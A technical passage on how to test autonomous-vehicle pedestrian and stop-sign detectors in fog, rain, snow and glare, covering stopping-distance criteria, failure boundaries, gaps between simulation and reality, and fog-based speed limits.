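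The rain scores have another problem. As the rain filter grew stronger, the average confidence of all four detectors dropped sharply at about 40% and again at about 60%. In snow, it fell sharply between 0 and 2.5% and then rose again. Four different networks are unlikely to share the same weak points, and Pettersen and Zhu attribute the drops to the filters, whose severity evidently doesn't increase smoothly. Three of the detectors have average rain scores of 0.39 or 0.40, and Faster R-CNN has 0.62. These scores are suspiciously close to the two drops, so they may reflect the filter as much as the detectors.

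In any sweep, if several unrelated detectors fail at exactly the same setting, the engineer should look at the images on either side of it before attributing the failure to the networks, because the simulator may have changed the scene at that point. In CARLA, for example, the street lights come on when the sun's altitude drops below 0.8°.

### From detection to braking

None of these scores measures whether the car could have stopped. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), included stopping distance in the test. A simulated car drove at a steady 30 mph towards a stop sign in CARLA. The first set of 972 runs combined 243 weather settings (three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun azimuth and sun altitude) with four levels of obstruction. The sign was unobstructed, slightly covered by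 an ambulance, moderately covered by an ambulance, or hard to make out against a fire engine parked behind it. A second set of 1,056 runs used finer weather steps and more obstacles, including trees, poles, graffiti and altered signs.

Five detectors looked at each frame: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR. Any confidence below 0.20 counted as zero. The average of the five then had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance of the sign, and it had to stay there. The study calculates that distance as

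stopping distance = s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f),

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyre and road. The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. At 48.29 km/h (30 mph) with a reaction time of one second, the car needs 13.4 + 12.4 = 25.8 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 13.4 + 37.3 = 50.7 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25).

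These distances are longer than the bus shelter distances, which were 19.5 metres on a dry road and 24.7 on a wet one. On a dry road, nearly all of the difference comes from the reaction time, which is one second here and half a second for the bus shelter. On a wet road, most of it comes from the friction coefficient, f. The value used here, 0.25, corresponds to a deceleration of only 2.4 m/s², while the bus shelter figure of 5 m/s² corresponds to f = 0.52. The team took 0.25 from a range of 0.1 to 0.6, which covers icy roads as well as wet ones.

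The NIST study judged every run, including those in heavy rain, against a single dry-road distance of 25.55 metres. By the study's formula, the detectors would have to find the sign almost 25 metres earlier on a wet road, so some rainy runs that passed may have been failures. The farthest distance in the case studies is 43.55 metres, so those runs couldn't have shown whether the detectors met the wet-road limit.

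### A stop sign behind an ambulance

Run 117 is the study's clearest example of late detection. There was no rain, cloud or fog, and the sun stood at 23°. A parked ambulance partly covered the stop sign. When the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the detectors' average confidence was effectively zero, and it passed 0.75 only when the car was within 13.55 metres. The detectors were at least 12 metres, or 0.9 seconds, late. With a reaction time of one second, the car would have travelled another 13.4 metres before the brakes acted, reaching the sign at almost full speed.

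The weather was clear, so the ambulance caused the failure. The study doesn't report how much of the sign was visible at each distance, so part of the delay may be due to the ambulance blocking the view rather than to the detectors. A run with a perfect detector would separate these two causes.

Averaging five detectors is also an odd test, since a car may use only one of them. If four detectors give the sign 0.95 and the fifth misses it, the average is 0.76 and the run passes, although a car using the fifth detector would have driven on. If three give it 0.95 and two miss it, the average is 0.57 and the run fails, although a car using any of the three would have stopped. The required average of 0.75 is also strict. A run would fail if all five detectors gave the sign 0.70, although most software would accept a detection with that score.

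The team used disagreement between detectors as a warning sign, but detectors can also agree because they all miss the same object. In a test with a real car at 25 mph, a person stood partly in front of a stop sign. At the stopping distance of 19 metres, all five detectors gave the sign a confidence of about zero, so their disagreement was also close to zero. Their average confidence passed 0.75 only just before 13 metres.

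The study describes selected runs and gives no overall failure rate. Its stopping-distance criterion also applies to pedestrians, but the distances it reports don't, because a stop sign stays still and always has the same shape and colours.

### The criterion at the bus shelter

For the bus shelter, a run can count as a success if the detector returns a correct box (overlap of at least 0.5) in three consecutive frames and the third comes before the car is within 19.5 metres of the pedestrian. On a wet road the limit is 24.7 metres. The car covers about 0.45 metres between frames, so the first of the three boxes has to appear by 20.4 metres on a dry road and 25.6 metres on a wet one. The pedestrian comes into view at 29.7 metres.

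The confidence threshold must stay the same in every cell, because changing it partway through a sweep would mix the effect of the weather with that of the threshold. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), by contrast, examines whether a different threshold for each kind of weather can recover lost recall.

The engineer should record the distance at which the detector confirmed the pedestrian as well as a pass or fail mark, because the mark alone leaves out useful information. The table shows what follows from that distance, assuming the usual half-second delay before braking.

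| Car's distance at confirmation | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 27 m | stops, 7.5 m to spare | stops, 2.3 m to spare |
| 23 m | stops, 3.5 m to spare | hits at 15 km/h |
| 18 m | hits at 17 km/h | hits at 29 km/h |
| 11 m | hits at 39 km/h | hits at 42 km/h |

The runs in the last two rows all fail on both surfaces, but an impact at 17 km/h is much less likely to kill the pedestrian than one at 42 km/h.

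Suppose a car needs 19.5 metres to stop on a dry road and 24.7 metres on a wet one. In fog with 100 metres' visibility, its detector confirms 45 of 50 pedestrians while they are at least 19.5 metres away, but only 36 while they are at least 24.7 metres away. Recall in time to stop is therefore 90% on the dry road and 72% (interval 58–83%) on the wet one. Both figures use the same images, so the extra failures come entirely from the longer braking distance. Real wet asphalt would also change the images.

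Each cell also needs runs without the pedestrian, in which any three consecutive false pedestrian boxes count as a false alarm. Otherwise, a detector that reports people everywhere would pass the whole sweep. If fifty such runs produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%, so fifty runs can rule out only frequent false alarms.

### Placing the boundary between two cells

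Suppose the detector must achieve 90% recall in time to stop. With 100 runs per cell, it reaches 94% when the fog leaves 40% of the pedestrian's contrast at 30 metres, and 82% when it leaves 20%. Linear interpolation puts the 90% point at 33% contrast, which corresponds to a visibility of about 82 metres.

That figure looks more precise than it is. The first cell's interval is 88% to 97%, so the true recall there may be below 90%, and the boundary could lie in thinner fog than either cell. The engineer should add a cell or two around the estimated crossing and report the boundary as a range of visibilities.

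If severity levels are widely spaced and performance falls steeply between them, the estimated point of failure can be badly wrong. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, added ten levels of fog to videos of drones. From clear air to the thickest fog, the detector lost 96% of its average precision, and much of the loss came in light to moderate fog. In one example frame, it found the drone at only the first two of the ten fog levels. Testing only clear air and the thickest fog would not have shown how early the detector fails. The result concerns drones, and the fog levels don't translate into visibility on a road because the fog was thickest at the centre of the picture instead of following measured distances.

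### When a detector fails and then recovers

Pettersen and Zhu tested each fog density in turn because a detector that fails at one density might pass at a higher one. There are good reasons to think this sometimes happens. If failure were monotonic, an engineer could find the boundary by repeatedly halving the range, which would take about six tests instead of the 41 in a sweep with 2.5% steps.

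Fog can make a pedestrian easier to see, as in the earlier example of a dark coat in front of an equally dark doorway 60 metres from the camera. The coat has a brightness of 60 and the fog 200. If t is the transmission over the 30 metres to the pedestrian, the transmission to the doorway is t², and the difference in brightness between coat and doorway is

(200 − 60) × (t − t²).

This difference rises from zero in clear air to a peak of 35 brightness levels at t = 0.5, which corresponds to a visibility of 130 metres, and then falls again. A detector that needs a difference of 25 levels would miss the coat in clear air, find it at visibilities between about 340 and 62 metres, and miss it again in thicker fog. A real detector would also use the face and legs, but the example requires only the ordinary fog equation.

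Light has similar effects. Hu and colleagues point out that brightening an image makes objects easier to see if the image is dark, but harder to see if it is already bright. As the sun rises, it can light up a pedestrian, shine into the lens or leave the picture, depending on its height.

*Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) tested six detectors on cars and pedestrians at seven rainfall intensities from 1 to 200 mm/h and seven fog densities. Scores fell roughly in line with fog density, but the effect of rain was "chaotic". One likely reason is that a few large streaks affect detection more than the total amount of water does, and their positions vary from image to image. At 200 mm/h, every detector did at least 12% worse than in clear weather, and some did 25–30% worse.

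Detection can also come and go during a single approach. In run 325 of the NIST study, with rain at night and the same ambulance, average confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 at 13.55 and passed 0.75 about a metre later. The lapse was worse in a real car at 10 mph. Its detectors' confidence in the sign was high from 28 metres to about 12, then dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres and recovered at about 7, just before the stopping distance of 6. This run would easily pass a criterion that required only one crossing of 0.75, but a braking system that needs continued detection might have released the brakes. The engineer should therefore also record any gap in detection between confirmation and standstill.

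Some apparent recoveries are due to chance. If the true recall is 92% in every cell, a cell of 50 runs will still score below 90% about a fifth of the time. A sweep of ten such cells would produce about two false failures on average, and an engineer who placed the boundary at the first one would set it far too early. Adding finer steps makes this worse, because each new cell is another chance of a false failure.

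The sweep should cover the whole range, including settings beyond the first failure. When a single cell fails between two that pass, more runs with new pedestrians and random seeds will show whether the failure is real. If it persists, the detector has two regions of failure, and a single visibility limit can't describe them.

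## Comparing simulated failures with real ones

A sweep finds the failure boundary inside a simulator. On a real street, the same detector may start to miss the pedestrian in thinner or thicker fog, or it may miss different people. This difference is the simulation-to-reality gap. An engineer can measure it by answering four narrow questions, since asking whether a simulator is "realistic" is too vague.

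| Question | What to compare | What a good match supports |
|---|---|---|
| Do the pictures match? | Contrast, edges and brightness | Trusting that a setting produces the intended weather |
| Does recall fall by the same amount? | The loss between clear air and bad weather | Estimating a visibility limit |
| Do conditions and detectors rank in the same order? | The order of their recall | Deciding which condition or detector is worse |
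| Do the same scenes fail? | The result of each matched pair | Using simulated failures to find real ones |

A simulator can rank weather conditions correctly but get the size of their effects wrong. Suppose that on a real street, rain lowers recall from 95% to 85% and fog lowers it to 70%, while in simulation recall falls from 95% to 65% in rain and 35% in fog. An engineer using the simulation would correctly treat fog as the bigger problem. But the simulated loss is three times the real loss in rain and more than twice the real loss in fog, so a visibility limit based on the simulation would be much too strict.

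A detector can have the same recall in real and simulated fog but miss different kinds of pedestrians. If it misses 20 of 100 in each, the 20 might be adults in dark coats in real fog and children in the simulator. An engineer who studied only the simulated misses would then work on the wrong weakness.

Visual similarity between simulated and real images doesn't show that a detector will fail in the same way on both. In FogDrive, the program that restored foggy images most faithfully improved detection no more than a much cruder one did. Lambertenghi and colleagues show a real camera frame beside a comparable simulated one and mark differences in the overall appearance, the car, the road markings and the road users. They note that finding out whether any of these differences changes a test result would need a separate investigation.

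Lambertenghi and colleagues selected 235 studies from 4,195 publications for their survey, and 94% of those studies report some procedure for measuring the gap between simulation and reality or validating a way to reduce it. Only 61, about a quarter, report measurements from more than one of four groups: what the sensors perceive, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes. Even when one of those 61 studies reports differences in both the images and the driving, that doesn't show that one caused the other.

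The survey also distinguishes real-world information used to build a simulation from real-world evidence used to test it. An engineer might build the bus shelter scene from laser scans and photographs of an actual street. That would make the scene look right, but it would not be evidence that the detector misses the same people on the actual street.

### Building matched pairs

All four questions need pairs of scenes, one real and one simulated, with the same layout, camera and weather. Fadl, Schön and colleagues, in *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*, describe recordings that could supply the real half. In the CARISSMA hall in Germany, they placed a pedestrian dummy at ten distances from 5 to 50 metres and filmed it in dry air, artificial rain and fog. For the bus shelter, the procedure could be as follows:

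1. Set up a shelter and a dummy on a track or in a weather hall, and survey their positions. Fadl and colleagues could return their sensors to the same place on another day to within about 5 cm lengthways and 8 cm sideways.
2. Copy the layout into the simulator, including the distance to the background. Give the simulated camera the real one's height, focal length and exposure.
3. Compare the pair in clear air. If the detector already behaves differently there, the weather model isn't the cause.
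4. Make the fog or rain and measure it during the recording. Indoor fog drifts, so Fadl and colleagues recommend using images that span at least 30 seconds, together with the average visibility over that time.
5. Set the simulator to the measured visibility and run the same detector on both sets of images, with the same confidence threshold.
6. Repeat some of the real recordings. If two recordings of one scene often give different results, the engineer can hardly expect a simulator to match either of them closely.

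The image check can then focus on the features the detector is thought to rely on. When visibility is 50 metres and the pedestrian is 30 metres away, the coat and the shelter panel should keep 17% of their clear-air contrast in both the real and the simulated image. If the contrast agrees but the real outline is blurrier, the simulated fog probably lacks the blur that the fog equation leaves out.

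### Counting matches and mismatches

Suppose the engineer has 100 pairs with different clothing, body sizes and positions. In clear air, the detector finds every pedestrian on the track and in the simulator. In fog, it gives these results:

| | Missed on the track | Found on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in simulation | 12 | 15 |
| Found in simulation | 6 | 67 |

Fog lowers recall by 18 percentage points on the track and 27 in simulation. The difference is 9 points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 18, so even 100 pairs give only weak evidence that the simulated fog is too harsh.

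The engineer needs two figures to check whether the same scenes fail in simulation and on the track. The simulator reproduced 12 of the 18 real misses (67%), and 12 of the 27 simulated misses (44%) also occurred on the track. If the two sets of misses were unrelated, they would have only about five pedestrians in common, so the simulator clearly predicts real misses better than chance. Overall agreement is a poor measure because a simulator whose fog never caused a miss would match the track on 82 of the 100 pairs, more than the 79 matched here.

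To check the ranking, the engineer repeats the test in other conditions and sees whether each pair of conditions has the same order in simulation as in the real data. Four conditions give six pairs. A simulator that ranked the conditions at random would have a one-in-six chance of getting at least five pairs right, so a matching ranking of four conditions is weak evidence unless the differences between them are large.

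Repeating only the simulated failures on a track can't reveal real failures that the simulator missed. Suppose a sweep of 1,000 scenes has 200 failures and 800 passes, and the engineer repeats a random 30 of each on a track. Half of the failures recur, and three of the 30 passes fail. Scaled up to the full sweep, that is about 100 real failures among the simulated failures and 80 among the passes, so the sweep would have found only 56% of the real failures. The estimate of 80 is very uncertain, because three in 30 is compatible with anything from about 28 to 205 missed failures.

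### When two simulators disagree

Running the same scenes in two simulators is a cheaper way to see how much to trust individual results. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) did this with the commercial simulators PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They tested PeVi, an industrial system that uses a sensor to locate objects near the car's path and a camera to decide whether those objects are pedestrians. PeVi warns the driver but doesn't brake.

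The scene was kept as simple as possible, with a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. A search algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed. In each simulator, the search ran 40 times for 150 minutes, and ten scenarios were kept from each run. All 800 scenarios ended in a collision or a near miss. PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of the 400 PreScan scenarios (57%) and 236 of the 400 Pro-SiVIC scenarios (59%).

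The two simulators had similar failure rates. Borg and colleagues then ran each set of scenarios in the other simulator, counting a failure when PeVi did not detect the pedestrian in a collision or near miss.

| Scenarios found in | Result there | Failed in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 failed | 78 (34%) |
| PreScan | 171 detected | 38 (22%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 failed | 212 (90%) |
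| Pro-SiVIC | 164 detected | 0 |

Scenarios that failed in PreScan were only somewhat more likely to fail in Pro-SiVIC, at 34% compared with 22%. Failures in Pro-SiVIC were reproduced very well in PreScan. Borg and colleagues suspect the mismatch comes from differences in how the simulators move cars and people and in their built-in sensors, but they don't isolate the cause.

Differences in how the car and pedestrian moved seem to have mattered more than differences in what PeVi could detect. Of the 151 PreScan failures that did not recur in Pro-SiVIC, 106 were no longer even near misses. In the other 45, the car and the pedestrian still came dangerously close, but PeVi detected the pedestrian. The simulated pedestrians also looked different. PreScan used a man who ran with swinging arms, and Pro-SiVIC used a woman who pumped her arms like a sprinter.

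Even the apparent causes of failure differed between the simulators. Most PreScan failures occurred when the car was travelling above 68 km/h, while the best predictors of failure in Pro-SiVIC were the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only explanation that held in both was that PeVi failed whenever the car was travelling at 72 km/h or more.

For the bus shelter, the engineer can remove much of this variation by recording the car's and pedestrian's positions once and replaying them in both simulators. Any remaining difference comes from the pictures or from the detector's own randomness. Borg and colleagues recommend using more than one simulator. If two simulators disagree about a scene, that is a good reason to put it on the track list. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both may share a fault, such as fog that leaves outlines too sharp. The weather in this experiment never changed,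 so simulators may agree even less about rain and fog.

### Real camera images in measured weather

MuFoRa's fog recordings start at a visibility of about 8 metres and continue as visibility rises to 100 metres. Fadl and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO11x and DETR, on samples of the images. The table also gives the remaining contrast that the fog equation predicts at each distance. A dash in the detector columns means the detector returned no box with confidence of at least 0.5.

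| Conditions | Distance to dummy | Contrast left | YOLO11x confidence | DETR confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 50 m | 100% | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Fog, 100 m visibility | 20 m | 55% | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Fog, 30 m visibility | 10 m | 37% | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Fog, 10 m visibility | 10 m | 5% | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 40 m | not calculated | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 50 m | not calculated | – | 0.83 |
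| Rain, 100 mm/h | 40 m | not calculated | – | 0.87 |

The fourth row is the most useful for checking a simulator. Both detectors found the dummy with high confidence, although only 5% of the contrast should remain and the hypothetical detector in the earlier bus shelter calculations needed 25%. If YOLO11x misses the same dummy in simulated fog with the same visibility, the simulated fog is probably too harsh for a large, nearby figure.

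The 5% is only approximate, because the instrument measured visibility at one spot and the fog moved around the hall. If the visibility between the camera and the dummy was really 15 metres, about 14% of the contrast remained. A simulator that seems wrong by a factor of two or three could therefore be accurate for the visibility it was given.

In the rain results, DETR detected the dummy at distances where YOLO11x missed it, and the engineer can check whether the simulation reproduces this ranking. But the two networks' confidence scores aren't on the same scale, and YOLO11x might have detected the dummy more often with a lower threshold. The engineer should choose thresholds that give both detectors the same number of false alarms and then compare the real ranking with the simulated one.

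These scores can't measure how much recall falls, because they all come from one stationary male dummy. Confidence can stay high while the detector misses other people. The hall also doesn't reproduce wind. Even so, an engineer can use the recordings to check a simulated camera against known distances and measured visibility, which is seldom possible with photographs from ordinary drives.

### Physics-based sensor models

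A sensor model can follow the laws of physics and still produce wrong results if nobody calibrates it. Lidar in fog is a good example because fog weakens the laser pulse on its way to the pedestrian and back, and also reflects some of the light itself. The lidar usually takes the strongest reflection as the object, so in dense fog it can report a cloud of points around the car instead of the pedestrian.

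In *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) added a physical fog model to the simulator CARLA, whose built-in lidar ignored fog. They ran three driving programs through eight traffic scenarios, ten times each. With the original lidar, InterFuser, a program that combines lidar and cameras, passed 82.5% of its runs in clear air and 76.3% at a visibility of 50 metres. With the physical fog model, it passed only 50% at 50 metres. Tests with the original lidar would therefore have made InterFuser look much safer in fog than tests with the new one.

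Li and colleagues also report finding about four times as many dangerous cases as an earlier tool, DriveFuzz. Both tools ran in the same simulated fog, so that figure measures their search algorithm and provides little evidence about the lidar model. Their algorithm started with five circumstances that they already knew to be risky in fog, such as small road users and slow vehicles ahead, and unlike DriveFuzz, it could change the models of the other road users.

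The researchers did not compare the new failures with failures in real fog, which makes one of their results hard to interpret. When visibility was below 100 metres, the driving software Autoware mistook fog reflections for obstacles so consistently that the researchers stopped testing it. This could be a serious flaw in Autoware, or the simulated reflections could be too strong.

Chamber measurements suggest that such errors can be large. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues, 2024) reports radar and lidar measurements of a pedestrian dummy at eight distances from 3 to 44 metres, in rain of 16 and 98 mm/h and in fog with visibilities of about 6 and 20 metres. It compares the results with standard formulas for how weather weakens each signal.

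For lidar in rain, the formula needed only a small correction. For lidar in fog, they multiplied the predicted weakening of the signal by 0.199, so the standard formula had overstated it about fivefold. The correction may also be compensating for other errors in their model, and it rests on just two fog densities. Li and colleagues used a different formula, so the factor doesn't carry over to their simulator. But it shows why a physical model needs to be checked against at least a few measurements before anyone relies on the size of the effects it predicts.

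Weihmayr and colleagues also recorded each weather condition without the dummy so they could subtract the lidar points caused by water droplets. In the heaviest rain, the radar gave more points than expected on the dummy at distances up to 15 metres. The runs without a pedestrian at the bus shelter allow a similar check for a camera.

Timing needs calibration as well. Li and colleagues found that if a simulator runs slower than real time while the driving software follows an ordinary clock, the software sends commands at the wrong rate. They solved this by making the software read the simulator's clock. Suppose the simulator takes two seconds to produce one second of driving at the bus shelter, and the detector needs 100 milliseconds per image. Without a correction, only 50 milliseconds pass in the simulated street while the detector works, so the car seems to react 0.67 metres earlier than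 it would in reality. The engineer should measure the delay on the car's own computer and add it to every run.

### Snow in real and generated pictures

Average precision for pedestrians was highest in snow in one set of real photographs and lowest in snow in a set of generated images. In *t-RAIN*, Marathe and Prabhu (2023) ran the same Faster R-CNN detector on 766 photographs from DAWN, a collection of traffic scenes in bad weather, and on 810 images from WEDGE, which the image generator DALL-E 2 produced from text descriptions.

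| Weather | Real photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 82.7 | 22.3 |
| Rain | 73.5 | 29.7 |
| Fog | 73.3 | 62.3 |
| Dust | 59.7 | 60.9 |

Of the six comparisons between two kinds of weather, five come out in the opposite order in the generated pictures and the real photographs. The comparison between rain and fog means little, because their scores in the real photographs are practically equal. The reversal for snow is far too large to dismiss that way. An engineer relying on the generated pictures would have ranked snow as the worst problem, when it was the least serious in the real photographs.

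The cause may have little to do with snow. The two sets show different streets and different people, and if the generator tended to draw small or oddly shaped pedestrians in its snow scenes, the detector would do badly on them in any weather. Matched pairs would separate the two explanations. DALL-E 2 is also an old image generator and works very differently from a driving simulator. The result is therefore a reason to be cautious about unpaired rankings, but it can't be used to estimate how far off CARLA's ranking would be.

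Marathe and Prabhu also report scores for the same type of detector after further training on the generated pictures. Its score for detecting people rose from 33.5 to 54.7 in generated pictures but fell from 70.3 to 54.3 in the real photographs. Some of what the detector learned about people in the generated pictures evidently didn't apply to real photographs.

### Real cars in fog and rain

The German motoring club ADAC has tested complete cars in artificial weather. Avto magazin's *Megla in dež razkrivata nevarno slabost sodobnih avtomobilov* (2026) reported in October that six cars drove at 30 km/h through heavy rain and dense fog in a weather hall in Roding, Germany. In one set-up, a floodlight imitated low sun shining through the fog. The cars had to brake for a stationary vehicle or a crossing adult. ADAC repeated each run several times, according to *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist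 Systems in Rain and Fog* by 4activeSystems, which supplied the dummies.

None of the cars got through every scenario without a fault:

- The Mercedes-Benz CLA did best and braked in time even in dense fog. In one run, though, it detected the crossing pedestrian, began to brake and then broke off for no apparent reason.
- The Nio EL6, which has both radar and a camera, did reasonably well overall but reacted inadequately or not at all when visibility fell below 20 metres.
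- The Tesla, which relies on cameras alone, had no trouble with rain or light fog. In harder conditions it detected the obstacle or issued a warning but did not make an emergency stop.
- The BYD had weaknesses in almost all conditions and practically stopped responding in heavy rain and dense fog, without telling the driver that its systems were impaired.

Dense fog was the hardest condition for many of the cars, so if heavy rain was much harder than dense fog in a simulated version of the test, the difference would need an explanation. Neither account gives the number of collisions in each condition, which an engineer would need to check the size of the effect.

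ADAC tested whole cars, so its results don't measure detection alone. The Tesla in particular shows how a car can recognize a pedestrian without braking. If a simulated detector found the pedestrian in all of the Tesla's difficult runs, the simulation might still be right, because the car's software could have required stronger evidence for an emergency stop.

Results at 30 km/h are also a poor guide to performance at 30 mph (48 km/h). Under the assumptions in the bus shelter example, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops in 9.1 metres on a dry road. In fog with 20 metres' visibility, a pedestrian at that distance keeps about 26% of their contrast. At 30 mph the car needs 19.5 metres to stop, and a pedestrian that far away keeps only 5%. A system could therefore pass comfortably at 30 km/h but have almost no contrast for detecting the pedestrian in time at 30 mph.

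Testing outdoors allows higher speeds but gives up control of the weather. In *ADAS Reliability against Weather Conditions*, Rahman, Liu and colleagues chose natural rain and snow because a moving test needs several hundred metres of road and typical weather chambers are too short. They ran 131 emergency-braking tests with a Toyota RAV4 and a Volkswagen Jetta, 78 of them in rain or snow. They couldn't keep the precipitation uniform between tests.

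Real tests can be as badly confounded as simulated ones, and this mix of tests allows few fair comparisons between clear weather and rain or snow. All of the Jetta's clear-weather tests used a dummy car, and all of its tests in rain or snow used a dummy pedestrian. No clear-weather test used the adult dummy. Only the RAV4 was tested with the child dummy in both conditions, 16 times in clear weather and 18 times in rain or snow. Both cars' braking systems also failed in tests at 50 to 60 km/h, so a failure at those speeds in the rain can't be attributed to the rain without a matching dry test.

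If a real car fails a test that the simulated car passes, the engineer can look for the reason by mixing real and simulated parts. Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test into six parts: the scenario, the other road users, perception, localisation (working out where the car is), the movement of the vehicle, and the computer that runs the driving software. For the bus shelter, the engineer could run the detector on real foggy images and calculate the braking, then feed simulated images to the car's own computer. If the detector finds the pedestrian in the real images but the car still doesn't stop, the fog model is unlikely to be the cause.

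### Reflective clothing

A separate ADAC study shows how a sweep can miss a weakness because none of its parameters controls the cause. ADAC tested six cars in the dark, with models ranging from BYD to Tesla, according to ntv's *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten* (2026). All six recognised an adult in an ordinary high-visibility vest in time, according to Hesse's *ADAC-Studie* (2026). But the systems failed with reflective work clothing and children's clothing, according to the headline of ADAC's press release, *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten* (2026). The cars had particular trouble with children in reflective clothing, often recognising them too late or not at all, according to Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht* (2026).

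The full grid for the bus shelter has 7,200 runs, and none would reveal this weakness if every pedestrian wore an ordinary coat. Adding a single reflective garment might not help either, because the obvious choice is the standard vest, and all six cars passed with that.

The simulator would also have to render reflective material accurately. Reflective strips send light back towards its source, so in the headlamp beam they look far brighter to the car's camera than the cloth around them. An ordinary simulated surface scatters light in many directions, so white stripes painted on a simulated jacket would be a poor substitute. The failures may occur because the bright strips break up the outline of the body, or because the camera shortens its exposure and the rest of the person goes dark. Once a night run with a real garment had confirmed that the simulated strips were bright enough, an engineer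 could test both explanations in simulation by changing the brightness and position of the strips separately.

### The case for simulation

Real tests have their own errors, and some are larger than the effects a sweep is meant to measure. In the chamber used by Weihmayr and colleagues, fog with a nominal visibility of 20 metres varied between 17 and 23. For a pedestrian 15 metres away, the remaining contrast therefore ranged from 7% to 14%. If a new version of the detector did better than the old one in that chamber, the reason might be that the fog was thinner during its test. A simulator can show both versions the same fog, frame by frame.

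A simulator keeps an exact record of the scene, so it can measure the occlusion ratio even in thick fog, when nobody on a track could. It can also remove the fog in the middle of a run while leaving the drops on the windscreen, which is impossible in a weather hall.

Some scenes are too dangerous or too rare to stage outside a simulator. Tests in which a pedestrian steps out in front of a real car have to use a dummy, which has one build, one face and a limited way of walking. Low sun during a downpour might last ten minutes on an autumn afternoon. A simulator can repeat those conditions while twenty different people cross at five bus stops.

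The strongest argument for simulation is that it can be useful without being accurate. In the example with 100 pairs, the simulator exaggerated the effect of the fog, and more than half of its failures were false alarms. But an engineer who repeated its 27 failures on the track would find 12 real ones, compared with about five in 27 scenes picked at random. The engineer would still have to repeat some of the simulated passes, because the other six real failures are among them.

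## Using the results for operating limits, retraining and safety evidence

Engineers can use a failure boundary most directly to set a speed limit. A detector that finds pedestrians too late at 30 mph in thick fog may still find them in time at 20 mph. Where slowing down isn't enough, engineers can try to repair the detector. Either way, they will probably have to show their evidence to an approval authority.

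### A speed limit for fog

The hypothetical detector from the earlier calculations finds pedestrians at up to 0.46 times the visibility. For a car at 30 mph on a wet road, its failure boundary is a visibility of about 53 metres. A rule that allowed 30 mph down to that visibility would leave no margin for errors in the simulator or in the car's measurement of the fog.

Suppose track tests show that the real detector needs up to 30% more visibility than the simulated one, and the car's visibility reading can be 20% too high. The lowest reading at which the car may drive at 30 mph is then 53 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 83 metres.

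| Speed | Stopping distance, wet | Visibility at the failure boundary | Lowest permitted reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 24.7 m | 53 m | 83 m |
| 25 mph | 18.1 m | 39 m | 61 m |
| 20 mph | 12.5 m | 27 m | 42 m |

Multiplying the two margins is cautious because it assumes that both errors are at their worst together. If the sweep gives the boundary as a range, the calculation should start from the end with the better visibility. The table has no permitted speed for visibility below 42 metres, so until the sweep covers slower speeds, a driverless car in those conditions would have to find somewhere safe to stop.

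A rain limit based on track tests should use the measured rainfall. If a detector passed at a nominal 50 mm/h at CARISSMA, the figures Xia and colleagues cite support a limit of about 31 mm/h at most.

Detection range also depends on the camera's age. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver-assistance systems, defines detection range as the distance at which a system can reliably recognise an object, allowing for sensor deterioration over the sensors' lifetime. A sweep with a spotless simulated lens leaves out this deterioration, so it gives the range of a new car.

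### Measuring the fog from a moving car

The same regulation defines a system's boundaries as verifiable or measurable limits or conditions. The extinction coefficient meets that definition in a simulator, but a car on the road has to estimate it. The nearest weather station may be several kilometres away and in different fog.

A vehicle could estimate visibility from the lane markings. If the white paint appears 80 units brighter than the asphalt at 10 metres and 32 units brighter at 30 metres, the extra 20 metres of fog let through 40% of the light. That gives β = −ln 0.4/20 = 0.046 per metre and a visibility of 65 metres, for which the speed limit in the table is 25 mph. The method fails if the paint is worn, if headlamps light the nearer marking more strongly, or if a puddle covers one of the markings.

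Fog is hard to recognise from camera images. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a November 2026 study from Florida Gulf Coast University, weather estimators that used only camera images could not isolate fog. The fog limit therefore needs its own test, which compares the car's visibility readings with an instrument's.

For glare, the car can calculate the sun's position from its location, its heading and the time. It still needs the camera to check whether a cloud or a building hides the sun.

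The car should slow down as soon as the reading falls below a limit, but speed up only after the reading has stayed above it for perhaps a minute. Otherwise it would keep speeding up and braking in patchy fog.

### Weighting failures by exposure

To estimate overall risk, the engineer weights each cell's miss rate by how often cars meet pedestrians in those conditions. In this invented example, a miss means the detector did not find the pedestrian in time for the car to stop.

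| Condition | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry and clear | 90% | 1% | 0.90 points |
| Rain | 8% | 4% | 0.32 points |
| Low sun ahead | 1.5% | 20% | 0.30 points |
| Fog below 100 m | 0.5% | 50% | 0.25 points |

The contributions add up to an overall miss rate of 1.77%. An unweighted average of the four miss rates would be 18.75%, more than ten times as much. Fog has by far the highest miss rate but accounts for only 14% of the misses. About half of all misses happen in clear weather.

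The weights should be based on each condition's share of pedestrian encounters, which can differ from its share of driving hours. If fog covers 1% of driving hours but half as many people are out walking as in other weather, it accounts for about 0.5% of encounters.

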